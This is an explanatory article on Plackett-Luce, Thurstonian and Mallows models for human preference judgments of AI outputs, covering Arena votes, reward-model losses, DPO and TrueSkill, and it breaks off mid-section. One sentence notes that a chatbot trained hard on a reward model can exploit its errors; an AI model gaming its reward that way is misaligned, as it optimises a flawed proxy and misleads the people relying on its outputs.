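# Plackett-Luce, Thurstone and Mallows models of human judgments of AI outputs

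## What human judgments of AI outputs look like and how a ranking model is fitted to them

Developers of AI systems often ask people which of several outputs is better, because much of what matters in an answer, such as its clarity or tone, has no automatic test. These judgments are noisy, since two people may disagree about the same pair of answers and one person may choose differently on another day. A statistical model of rankings turns many such judgments into a score for each output or AI system, or into a single order. The models in use come from work published by Louis Thurstone in 1927, Colin Mallows in 1957, Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975.

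In the Plackett-Luce model, every item has a positive weight, and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining item, with each item's chance of being picked proportional to its weight. For two items, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice for chatbots. In a Thurstonian model, normal (bell-curve) noise is added to each item's score at every judgment, and the person ranks the items by the resulting scores. A Mallows model uses one central order instead of scores, and a ranking's probability falls exponentially with the number of pairs it orders differently from the central order. Some argue that no single score or order is enough for any of these models, because judges want different things and preferences are sometimes circular.

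### The forms that judgments take

The most common form of human judgment is the pairwise comparison, in which a person judges which of two outputs is better. The largest public collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site formerly run by the research organisation LMSYS and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote.

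Ties are too common to ignore. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 Arena comparisons were ties. The simplest treatment gives each side half a win, so six wins, two losses and two ties count as seven wins in ten. Other models treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. One classic version assumes that a voter declares a tie whenever the two answers seem closer in quality than some threshold. When all pairs of chatbots shared one threshold, Ameli and colleagues found errors above 10% on ties. Letting the threshold vary with the two chatbots cut the errors a hundredfold, so the tendency to tie depends on more than the gap in quality.

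A vote of "both are bad" judges the answers against the voter's own standard. Analysts often drop these votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does. There is good reason to keep them separate from decisive votes, which pick a winner, because voters can become harder to satisfy without changing which answer they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found this in 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, however, the stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

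Relative judgments are steadier, but Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that these judgments do not measure absolute quality. In models that use latent scores (unobserved numbers that stand for the quality of an output or system), adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions. A chatbot at the top of a leaderboard may therefore still give answers that most people find poor.

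*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wider range of forms used by companies that collect preferences for training. Some ask for the strength of a preference, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" or on an eight-point scale that has no option for a tie. Most then discard the strength and keep only which response won. Meta used the strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Others collect a rating from 1 to 5 for each response and build pairs from the ratings. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Choosing one picture from four gives three pairwise results, all involving the winner, and leaves the order of the other three unknown.

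A full ranking gives the most information per judge. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these are far from independent, because one person produced them all from one reading. Lambert reports that when OpenAI shuffled such pairs into its training data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted to the quirks of particular prompts. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging over them. For the Starling family of chatbots, Starling's developers instead used a Plackett-Luce model, which treats the whole ranking as a single event.

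Three responses can be ranked in six orders, but nine can be ranked in 362,880, too many for any dataset to estimate the frequency of each order by counting. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that observed rankings are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A ranking model uses a few parameters to assign a probability to every order. The probability that A beats B is then the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that place A above B, so a Mallows model, which is defined on whole rankings, can also predict pairwise votes.

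### Many votes on a pair, or one

Leaderboards and reward models both use pairwise votes, and both commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, but they differ in how much evidence supports each score. A leaderboard ranks AI systems, which are few relative to the votes. The Arena data that Ameli and colleagues used covered 129 systems and 3,455 different pairs, with an average of about 400 votes per compared pair. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 systems, or about 100 votes for every possible pair, though the site does not spread them evenly. Each system is compared with many others, so its score is based on thousands of votes.

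In reward-model training, the items are single responses. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human preferences to score a response to a prompt. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares this use with leaderboards. A typical training set has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared only once. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, whereas a leaderboard only needs to estimate the scores of the systems already on it.

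Suppose a labeller prefers response X to response Y, and no one else sees the pair. X may be so much better that nearly everyone would choose it, or Y may be slightly better and this labeller in the minority. A single vote is consistent with both possibilities, so we need further assumptions to separate quality from noise. One is that responses with similar features get similar scores. The network builds this in by computing scores from the text itself, so votes on thousands of other pairs affect the scores of X and Y. Another assumption concerns the noise. According to Sun and colleagues, the usual training method assumes that every response has a fixed value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow one known distribution. They add that the same formula results if the randomness lies in the responses and the judges are perfectly consistent,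 so we cannot tell from a good fit where the noise comes from.

In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public dataset of 128,287 Arena comparisons among 53 systems, prompts almost never recur across pairs. A leaderboard compares the same systems repeatedly, but each pair of answers gets only about one vote. If one chatbot beats another two times in three, every voter might prefer its answer on two-thirds of the prompts and the rival's on the rest, or voters might split two to one on every prompt. The vote totals would be the same in both cases. A leaderboard model therefore treats differences between prompts and between voters as noise, along with plain inconsistency.

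### Fitting a model and measuring the fit

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the judgments people made. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that maximize this probability. Suppose three people compare A with B, and they choose A, A and B. If A beats B with probability p, and the votes are independent, the likelihood is p × p × (1 − p). It peaks at p = 2/3, the share of votes that A won.

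For a whole leaderboard, the calculation is the same with more factors. The analyst raises the probability of each outcome for each pair of systems to the number of times that outcome occurred, then multiplies the results. These probabilities all come from one set of latent scores through a link function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. Votes on A against B and on B against C therefore affect the estimate for A against C.

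Arena originally used Elo ratings, as chess does. These change slightly after every game, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrive. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update announced a switch to a Bradley-Terry model, which LMSYS found gave much more stable ratings.

Likelihoods shrink towards zero as votes accumulate, so analysts usually report log loss instead. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual outcome, averaged over all votes. Lower is better, and the parameters that minimise log loss on a set of votes also maximise the likelihood of those votes. Training a reward model also minimises log loss, with the network's weights as the parameters. The table compares three candidate values of p for the votes A, A, B. Its last column uses three new votes, two of which B happens to win.

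| Probability that A beats B | Likelihood of A, A, B | Log loss on A, A, B | Log loss on new votes B, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 0.148 | 0.637 | 0.868 |
| 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.838 | 1.570 |

The last column measures held-out fit, which is how well a fitted model predicts judgments that were not used to fit it. Here the value that best fits the first three votes predicts the next three worse than a coin flip would, because three votes were too few. Held-out fit guards against this kind of mistake only if the held-out judgments don't repeat information from the fitting data. If an analyst splits one person's ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs and puts some in each set, the test pairs partly repeat what was used to fit the model.

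An information criterion estimates the same thing without setting votes aside, by adding a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike criterion is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L the maximised likelihood; again, lower is better. On three votes split two to one, a model in which p is free scores 5.8 and a model that fixes p at one half scores 4.2, so the extra parameter does not improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. On thirty votes with the same split, the free model has the lower score, 40.2 against 41.6. The Bayesian criterion replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n, where n is the number of votes, which makes it stricter once there are eight or more votes. At thirty votes it scores both models at 41.59.

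Differences in log loss between rival models tend to look tiny. If people prefer A two times in three, a model that predicts exactly that probability has an expected loss of 0.637, against 0.693 for one that always predicts 50%. The largest possible expected improvement over even odds is therefore 0.057. With hundreds of thousands of votes, a gain in the third decimal place can be real but too small to matter to leaderboard readers.

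### Three meanings of "best"

A ranking model can be evaluated by how well it predicts human judgments, by whether it puts the outputs or systems in the right order, and by whether training on its scores produces a better AI system. People who claim that one ranking model beats another often conflate these criteria.

A model can get the order right and still predict votes badly. If it gave the true favourite in every pair a 99% chance of winning, its log loss would be terrible. In real data, predictions can also improve with little change in the order. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, corrected the Bradley-Terry model with four to six extra parameters and predicted held-out Arena votes better, mostly by modelling ties, but the order of the leaderboard barely moved. Ameli and colleagues likewise found that better handling of ties improved the fit most,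 while letting the noise of different chatbots correlate changed the rankings more. The top places stayed stable in all the versions they compared.

The "right order" also needs a definition. One could rank systems by their average chance of beating the others, or by the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the observed votes. These rules can produce different rankings from the same data when preferences are cyclic, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Frauen and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, to point out that no ranking method is best by every criterion.

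Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to order responses correctly, since the aim is to find the good ones, so any rescaling that keeps the order would work as well. That holds when a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the top score. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. If one chatbot earns 0 or 10 with equal chance and another always earns 4, the first has the higher average, 5 against 4. Replacing each reward with its square root keeps the individual responses in the same order but gives the second chatbot the higher average, 2 against about 1.6. Reinforcement learning is therefore sensitive to the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which depend on the link function.

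There is less direct evidence on this third question. Thies and colleagues found that the calibration of reward models, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities match the frequencies of human choices, correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy on a standard benchmark. They leave for future work how poor calibration affects the chatbots trained with these models. Lambert stresses that even a reward model that predicts human choices well is only a stand-in for what people want. A chatbot trained hard to score well on it can exploit its errors.

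### A running example

Suppose many people have compared two responses to a prompt, A and B, and preferred A two times in three. Many have also compared B with a third response, C, and preferred B two times in three. Nobody has compared A with C. How often should we expect people to prefer A to C?

The Plackett-Luce, Thurstonian and Mallows models can each reproduce both observed shares exactly. All three then have the same likelihood on the votes so far, and more votes on those two pairs would not distinguish them. Their predictions for A against C differ because their assumptions about how judgments go wrong differ. If no single score or order is enough to describe the judgments, the two observed shares do not determine the third.

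## The case for Plackett-Luce

In the running example, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that people will prefer A to C 80% of the time. The prediction follows from one assumption that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed about how people choose.

### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a person picks a favourite from a set of options. Luce's choice axiom relates this choice to the ones the same person would make from smaller sets. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, illustrates it with four soft drinks: Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite. Under the axiom, the probability that Coke is the favourite of all four equals the probability that the favourite is a cola, multiplied by the probability that Coke beats Pepsi when only those two are on offer. In general, if item r belongs to a set S, and S is part of a larger set T, then

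P(r chosen from T) = P(r chosen from S) × P(some member of S chosen from T).

The weights of the Plackett-Luce model come straight out of this equation. Let T be the full set of items, and let each item's weight be its probability of being the favourite in T. Rearranging the equation gives

P(r chosen from S) = weight of r ÷ sum of the weights in S.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same predictions as 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds between two items are the ratio of their weights, regardless of which other items are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether people's judgments have this property is an empirical question, but it is appealing when the aim is to score outputs. If judges prefer one answer to another by four to one, adding a third answer does not seem a good reason for that ratio to change. The property rules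 out Marden's example of a person who picks Coke 90% of the time from four drinks, but only 10% of the time once Sprite is removed.

The axiom also assumes nothing about how a judge thinks, since it constrains only observable choices. Economists call the resulting formula the multinomial logit model and use it extensively (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

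### From choices to rankings

The model gets from choices to rankings by having the judge pick the best remaining item again and again, which Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, call repeated selection. This needs a further assumption, that each choice depends only on which items remain and not on how the earlier choices went. The probability of a ranking is then a product of choice probabilities. For items with weights a, b and c,

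P(A, then B, then C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c).

Robin Plackett presented the model as a description of a horse race, in which a horse's weight is its chance of winning. Marden also gives a version in which a vase holds four red balls for every two blue and one green. Someone draws balls at random, putting each one back, and writes down each colour the first time it appears. The order of the colours on the list follows a Plackett-Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1.

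These weights fit the running example. A beats B with probability 4/6, or two in three, and B beats C with probability 2/3. The prediction for the pair that nobody has compared is 4/5, or 0.80. In terms of odds, A is favoured 2 to 1 over B and B is favoured 2 to 1 over C, and the model multiplies these to get 4 to 1. If a judge ranks all three responses, the six possible orders have these probabilities:

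| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21, or 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21, or 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35, or 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35, or 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21, or 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21, or 0.048 |

The three rankings that place A above C have a total probability of 0.80, which is also the probability that a judge who sees only A and C prefers A. The two probabilities match for every pair and for lists of any length, so an analyst can estimate a single set of weights from pairwise votes and rankings of nine responses together.

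Other ways of building rankings lack this property. In the Babington Smith model, which Marden describes, a judge compares every pair independently and starts again whenever the results form a cycle. With the same pairwise probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, A finishes above C in 86% of the completed rankings, because discarding the cycles favours the stronger item. An analyst using this model must therefore treat a vote on a pair and the same pair's order within a ranking as different kinds of evidence.

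### The same formula from noisy scores

A second derivation starts from noisy latent scores, as a Thurstonian model does. Thurstone assumed normal noise, but Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later found that noise from a Gumbel distribution leads exactly to Luce's formula. The Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable is less than x is exp(−e^(−x)).

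Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. Let each item's score be the logarithm of its weight w. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y, the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of one per unit of time. An item's noisy score is therefore log w − log Y, which is highest for the item with the smallest Y/w. Y/w is the waiting time for an event with rate w, so the ranking is the order in which the items' events happen. If three items have rates 4, 2 and 1, the item with rate 4 ranks first with probability 4/7.

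Exponential waiting times are memoryless. When the first item finishes, the remaining waiting times have the same distribution as if the other items had just started, which gives the next factor in the formula. A judge who perceives every item once and sorts them therefore produces the same ranking probabilities as one who makes a series of fresh choices. The two procedures differ for most kinds of noise, and Marden is inclined to call the match "a bit of a fluke", but exponential waiting times also link the model to survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) develops this connection for the models used in AI training.

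For a single pair, only the difference between two noise terms matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread follows a logistic distribution, so the Plackett-Luce model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

With scores of 1.386, 0.693 and 0 (the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1), this formula again gives 2/3, 2/3 and 0.80.

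Yellott also proved that Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies the choice axiom for choices among three or more items, provided the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every item. For pairs, other noise distributions also work, because the difference between two independent draws is logistic for several distributions.

He then derived the Gumbel distribution from a premise weaker than the axiom. If someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses one from ten identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for any number of copies. The largest of ten Gumbel draws is also a Gumbel variable, shifted upwards by an amount that is the same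 for every drink and so cancels out. If the noise had a fixed maximum, then with enough copies the person would almost certainly choose the drink with the highest score. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the model, because someone who already believes in noisy scores can reach Luce's formula without assuming the axiom.

### Fitting the model

Plackett-Luce is also easy to fit, and this practical advantage is at least as important. Every factor in a Plackett-Luce probability is a simple fraction, so computing the likelihood of a dataset takes only arithmetic. If each item's weight is written as e^s, where s is its score, the logarithm of each factor is the chosen item's score minus log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …), where the sum runs over all the items still available. The subtracted term is convex in the scores, so each log factor is concave, and so is their sum, the log-likelihood.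 Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a program that keeps increasing the log-likelihood ends up at the best fit.

Seshadri and colleagues point out that fitting Plackett-Luce to rankings is the same task as fitting a choice model. A thousand rankings of nine items, for example, become 8,000 choices. By contrast, they note, finding the central order of a Mallows model is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

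Even with concavity, the data cannot determine the ratio of weights between two groups of items if nobody has compared items across the groups. Concavity also applies to the scores and not to the parameters of a neural network that computes them, so training a reward model still involves the usual difficulties of fitting a network.

Marden conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions produce approximately the same choice probabilities. If so, an analyst may as well use the most convenient one, which he guesses is the Gumbel.

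Plackett-Luce makes partial rankings easy to use when they give the order at the top. The analyst multiplies only the factors for the positions the judge filled. If a user selects one picture out of four, the likelihood is the selected picture's weight divided by the sum of all four weights. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses this form to compare a good response with several bad ones at once. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) derive training objectives for a single best choice and for an ordered top few. Methods from their framework outperformed competitive baselines on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the variant they single out for strong results uses a Mallows model.

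Other kinds of partial ranking are harder. Suppose a judge says that A and B are both better than C but does not order A and B. The analyst has to add the probabilities of the orders ABC and BAC, which gives 0.610. With five unordered favourites, the analyst has to add 120 probabilities. This problem arises in *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, where the data often show which items a user liked but not in what order.

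### From the formula to training losses

Reward models use the two-item formula, with the network's score for a response standing for the logarithm of its weight. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is σ(difference in scores), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Maximum likelihood then gives the standard loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response).

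If the network scores the chosen response 0.693 higher than the other, it gives that choice a probability of 2/3, and the loss is 0.405. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.099. Lambert calls this the canonical way to build a reward model.

OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, averaging it over the pairs in each labeller's ranking. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Training on each prompt's pairs together prevented overfitting and saved computation, because the network had to score each response only once.

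The average over pairs differs from the Plackett-Luce likelihood. For the ranking A, B, C in the running example, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 0.356, while the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.381. Over all six rankings, these products add up to only 0.822. The missing 0.178 is the probability of a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot occur in a ranking. Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore treats the pairs as independent when they are not. If the Plackett-Luce model is true, however, each pair has the same probabilities inside a ranking as outside it, so the method still estimates the right scores, with some loss of precision.

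Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model. A parameter β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible model for a given reward has a known form: its probability for a response is the reference model's probability, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and divided by a normalizing constant Z that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

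reward = β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) + β log Z.

Z can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z appears in both, so it cancels. The result is the reward-model loss with β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) in place of each score. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implied rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is 53%.

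Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for full rankings, since the constant also cancels from each factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the established reinforcement learning method in sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. This success is only weak evidence for the logistic curve, because the constant would cancel in any model that depends only on differences between scores, including one with normal noise.

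### Ranking from the worst up

The model's best-known formal oddity is that its probabilities depend on the direction of ranking. A Plackett-Luce process that repeatedly picks the best remaining response gives the same probabilities as one that repeatedly discards the worst only if all the weights are equal. Luce found a version of this result in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended it in 1960.

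In the running example, A should beat C 80% of the time whether the judge names the better response or the worse one. This kind of agreement holds for every pair only if each item's weight for being worst is proportional to one divided by its weight for being best, so A, B and C get 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The ranking A, B, C then has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381 from the bottom up, the same as from the top down. But the probability of A, C, B rises from 0.190 to 0.229, and that of B, A, C falls from 0.229 to 0.190. The probability of B, C, A rises from 0.057 to 0.095, and that of C, A, B falls by the same amount. The two directions give a ranking of three items the same probability only if the square of the middle item's weight equals the product of the other two, as it does for A, B, C, where 2 × 2 = 4 × 1. This is true of every order only if all three weights are equal.

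Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, traces the oddity to the skew of the Gumbel distribution. Picking the lowest noisy score is the same as flipping every sign and picking the highest, but a flipped Gumbel distribution has its long tail on the left instead of the right. A judge who perceives each item once and sorts the results will report the same ranking from either end, but their choices of the worst item will not follow Luce's formula. C comes last in 61% of the top-down rankings, whereas the formula with inverted weights gives 57%.

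The discrepancy is small. In a computer search over three-item cases, Yellott found that the probability of a ranking never differed by more than 0.05 between the two directions, which he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. A very large dataset could detect a difference of that size, since with 10,000 rankings of the same three responses, the standard error on each probability would be about 0.004. But preference datasets for training seldom contain many rankings of the same responses.

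Marden concludes that the axiom looks innocuous but is quite strong. Anyone who accepts it for choices of the best item has to explain why it should fail for choices of the worst. A defender can reply that annotators usually start from the top, but Marden thinks people probably mix approaches, and might first set aside the worst item and then sort the rest into groups. Pairwise votes are unaffected, because choosing the best first and choosing the worst first give the same probabilities for every pair. A Thurstonian model with normal noise gives each ranking the same probability from either end, because the noise is symmetric.

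## The case for Thurstonian models

Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. A person who compares the same two samples many times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone inferred in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that each sample's apparent excellence fluctuates around a usual value, and the judge prefers whichever sample looks better at that moment. Thurstonian models are attractive mainly because they let some items fluctuate more than others, and let some fluctuate together.

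### The law of comparative judgment

Suppose item i has latent score μi, and each judgment adds normal noise with variance σii. The judge prefers i to j when the difference between their noisy scores is positive. If the noise on all the items is jointly normal, this difference is also normal, with mean μi − μj and variance

sij = σii + σjj − 2σij.

The last term contains the covariance σij, which is positive when the two items tend to look better or worse together. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation puts it on a standard scale, so

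P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj)/√sij),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This is the law of comparative judgment.

Thurstone described two opposing effects on the covariance. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both samples, which makes the covariance positive. A sample that looks unusually fine can also make its neighbour look worse, and this contrast makes the covariance negative. He thought contrast was slight for complex things like handwriting and children's drawings, and was willing to treat their errors as uncorrelated.

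Thurstone simplified the law in stages. Case III sets every correlation to zero but gives each item its own variance. Case V also makes the variances equal. If each variance is 1, every sij is 2, and only the gap in scores matters. Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling". However, researchers often use it to analyse comparisons of image quality, according to *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo*, a simulation study of Case V's error bars.

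In the running example, A beats B two times in three. Φ(0.431) is 2/3, so the gap between their scores is 0.431 × √2, or 0.609. The gap between B and C is the same, which puts A 1.218 above C. Case V therefore predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability Φ(1.218/√2) = Φ(0.861), or about 0.806, compared with 0.80 under Plackett-Luce.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes the fluctuations normal, rather than claiming to have observed normal noise. He pointed out that experiments could test this definition, because the spacing has to come out the same whichever item's fluctuations are used to set it. Two items are not enough for such a test, since some gap between them fits any observed share of judgments. With three items under Case V, the shares for two pairs fix the spacing, so the model's prediction for the third pair can be tested.

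The law originally described one judge who repeats each comparison many times. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone applied Case V to a group of people who each judged a pair only once. This is closer to how people vote on chatbots. The noise then includes disagreement between people. He considered normally distributed noise a safe assumption for a group unless prejudices split it "in some curious way".

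### From pairs to rankings

A Thurstonian model also gives every ranking a probability, but the calculation is harder than for Plackett-Luce. For the ranking A, B, C, A's noisy score must exceed B's, and B's must exceed C's. These events are dependent because a high noise value for B makes the first less likely and the second more likely. The ranking's probability is the volume under the two-dimensional normal distribution of the score differences, A − B and B − C, where both are positive. In Case V the two differences have a correlation of −0.5, and numerical integration gives a probability of 0.380.

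| Ranking, best first | Case V | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 0.213 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.047 | 0.048 |

The equal entries in the Case V column come from the symmetry of normal noise. A is as far above B as B is above C, so C is exactly as likely to come between A and B as A is to come between B and C.

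Computing the probability of one ranking of nine responses requires an eight-dimensional integral, which has no simple formula. Estimating it by drawing noisy scores many times, sorting them and counting how often that ranking appears usually fails, because any one order of nine items is too rare. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, used a more efficient sampling method called Monte Carlo expectation maximization. It draws noisy scores that agree with each observed ranking, re-estimates the means and variances as if those scores were data, and repeats.

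Splitting the ranking into pairs takes less computation, because each pair requires only Φ. As with Plackett-Luce, this loses some precision but still estimates the right quantities if the model is true.

### Unequal and correlated noise

Mao and colleagues give some of the best evidence for unequal variances. They fitted a normal model with a separate variance for each item, along with Plackett-Luce and Mallows models, to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The normal model matched the observed pairwise shares much more closely than the other two. Sea urchin had the largest variance and tuna roll the smallest, which fits sea urchin's reputation as something people love or hate. A standard Plackett-Luce model cannot represent this difference because it gives every item the same amount of noise. The normal model had only 20 parameters, so overfitting probably doesn't explain its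 advantage.

The same model also fitted best on two tasks with correct answers, where people ranked sliding-tile puzzles by their distance from the solution and pictures by their number of dots. The estimated variances were more even on these tasks than for sushi, which suggests that much of the unequal noise in the sushi data came from differences in taste. AI outputs such as jokes or poems might divide people in the same way.

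When variances are unequal, equal vote shares can also correspond to unequal gaps between samples. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three samples, A, B and C, in which the standard deviation of B's noise is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Case V would make the two gaps equal. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* proposes a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V for a given set of data.

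Correlated noise is plausible for chatbots. Two versions of one chatbot may share a style that pleases some voters and annoys others. When a voter compares the two, the shared part of the reaction cancels out, so a small difference in quality decides more votes than it would between two unlike chatbots. A model with independent noise can only fit those lopsided votes with a larger gap in quality.

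A full covariance matrix for the 129 systems that Ameli and colleagues studied would have 8,385 separate entries. They reduced this number by giving each system its own variance and a position on a few shared factors. The variance of the difference between two systems is then the sum of their own variances plus the squared distance between their positions. With three factors and no ties, the model has 645 parameters, including the 129 scores. It improved the fit to chatbot votes only slightly. Ameli and colleagues also used a logistic curve in place of Φ, so an analyst can use Thurstone's covariances without assuming normal noise.

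The table below shows how much these choices matter in the running example. Every row reproduces the two observed shares of 2/3 exactly. Unless stated otherwise, the noise has variance 1 for each response and is uncorrelated across responses.

| Noise | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Equal and independent (Case V) | 0.806 |
| A's and C's noise has correlation 0.5 | 0.888 |
| A's and C's noise has correlation −0.5 | 0.759 |
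| B's noise has twice the standard deviation | 0.913 |
| B's noise has half the standard deviation | 0.752 |

When B is hard to judge, winning two-thirds of the votes against it takes a large gap in quality, so A must be far above C.

### What votes cannot determine

Thurstone recognised in 1927 that this flexibility can leave too many unknowns to solve for. If every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds one observed share and one new unknown, and he called the problem "insoluble". He therefore assumed a single correlation for the whole series. With n items there are then n(n − 1)/2 shares and 2n − 1 unknowns, so solving for them requires at least five items, which give ten shares for nine unknowns.

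If the covariances are free, the two shares in the running example only loosely constrain the third. The standard deviation of the difference between A and C can be anything from almost zero to the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs, so the predicted probability that A beats C can range from 2/3 to nearly 1.

Even when a model has enough restrictions to be solved, its covariance matrix remains undetermined. The covariances affect votes only through the variances of differences, sij, and Ameli and colleagues prove that many covariance matrices give the same sij. For example, if three responses, A, B and C, have independent noise with variance 1, every sij is 2. Raising A's variance to 2 and its covariance with each of the others to 0.5 leaves every sij unchanged. The variance of the difference between A and B, for instance, is 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. No number of votes could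 therefore show whether A is harder to judge than the others.

Full rankings cannot resolve this either, because they also depend only on differences. They do help determine the sij, because rankings of three items give five independent frequencies, while the scores and the variances of differences make up only four unknowns once the origin and unit are fixed.

The scale's origin and unit are both arbitrary, so an analyst has to fix them by convention. Doubling every score and every standard deviation, for example, changes no prediction. Claims that one output is noisier than another therefore need either an assumption about correlations, such as Mao and colleagues' assumption of independence, or evidence from outside the comparisons.

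### TrueSkill

Microsoft built the TrueSkill rating system for online games on Xbox. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it as a generalisation of Elo's chess ratings. Elo's original model treated each player's performance as normally distributed with a fixed variance, which is Thurstone's Case V, although most versions of Elo now use a logistic curve.

TrueSkill separates two kinds of uncertainty. A player's performance varies from game to game, and this noise never goes away. The system is also unsure of the player's skill, and this uncertainty shrinks as results come in. It represents its belief about each player's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β is the standard deviation of performance in a game, the probability that player 1 beats player 2 is

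Φ((μ1 − μ2)/√(2β² + σ1² + σ2²)).

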